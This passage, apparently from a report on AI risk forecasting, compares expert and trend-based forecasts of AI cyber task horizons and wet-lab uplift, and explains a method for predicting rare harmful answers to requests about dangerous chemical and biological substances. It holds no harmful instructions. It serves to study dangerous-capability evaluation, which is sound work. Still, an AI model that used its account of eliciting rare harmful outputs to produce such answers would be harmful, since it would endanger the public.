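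The experts' median forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, excluding Mythos Preview. Extending that trend from 1.5 hours would have given a forecast of about 6 hours for the end of the year. Mythos Preview's horizon was shorter than that, but more than seven months of the year were left, so extrapolating the trend would have been a better starting point than the panel's judgement.

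Extrapolated forecasts can also be wrong. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, a figure that still appears in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the older rate multiplies the time horizon by 2.8 and the newer one by 5.9. Leaving out any one model moved the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model explained the faster trend. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both rates.

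AISI had said that its fitted curve was not a prediction, so it is a little unfair to score it as one, but readers will still use a doubling time as a forecast. AISI could tell that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend but could not reliably measure by how much. Only six tasks in the test suite take experts eight hours or more, and the model completed all of them every time, even with the token limit. AISI's next forecast needs harder tasks as well as a steeper curve.

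For dangerous biology, experts have erred in both directions. Most participants in the epidemic survey didn't expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, which was at least five years too late. But experts overestimated how much AI would help a novice at the bench. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Forecasts for the group without AI were also too high, at 12% compared with an actual 6.6%. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group, while superforecasters said 16%. Parry and colleagues caution that the comparison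 between groups of forecasters is noisy.

Forecasts of which tasks a model can complete alone and forecasts of what people can achieve with its help have been wrong in opposite directions. A developer therefore needs to keep a separate record for each kind, and can't correct its forecasts by raising them all.

### Predicting what is too rare to see in a test

Some behaviours never appear in testing because testers make too few attempts. If a behaviour doesn't occur in 10,000 independent test runs, its true rate could still be about 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 occurrences over 10 million similar uses. *PosteriorBench* (2026) looks for ways to draw examples of a rare behaviour from a model without sampling enormous numbers of ordinary transcripts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several other new methods, including simulations of deployment, but notes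 that these simulations still lack the statistical resolution to measure very infrequent behaviour directly.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict rare behaviour from small tests. They built on earlier work that included Phuong and colleagues' 2024 study of dangerous capabilities. They measured the probability that each question would produce a harmful answer, which can be tiny but is rarely zero, rather than recording only whether it did. They then measured how that probability grew among the questions most likely to produce one as the set of questions got larger, and extrapolated the trend to larger sets.

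Suppose the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 (ignoring the minus sign). Under the pattern Jones and colleagues found, it shrinks by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold, to about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst question in 100,000 would then have a chance of about 1.7%. A tester who had asked each of 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

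They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set-ups for forecasting the single most dangerous question, 72% did. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

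The method depends on the ten worst questions in the test set, so an unlucky sample can skew its results. It also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers, and the simulated attackers in these experiments didn't adapt when an attempt failed. It would be hard to use at all for a long network attack, because each attempt can use tens of millions of tokens and a team can't easily calculate the probability that the whole attack succeeds.
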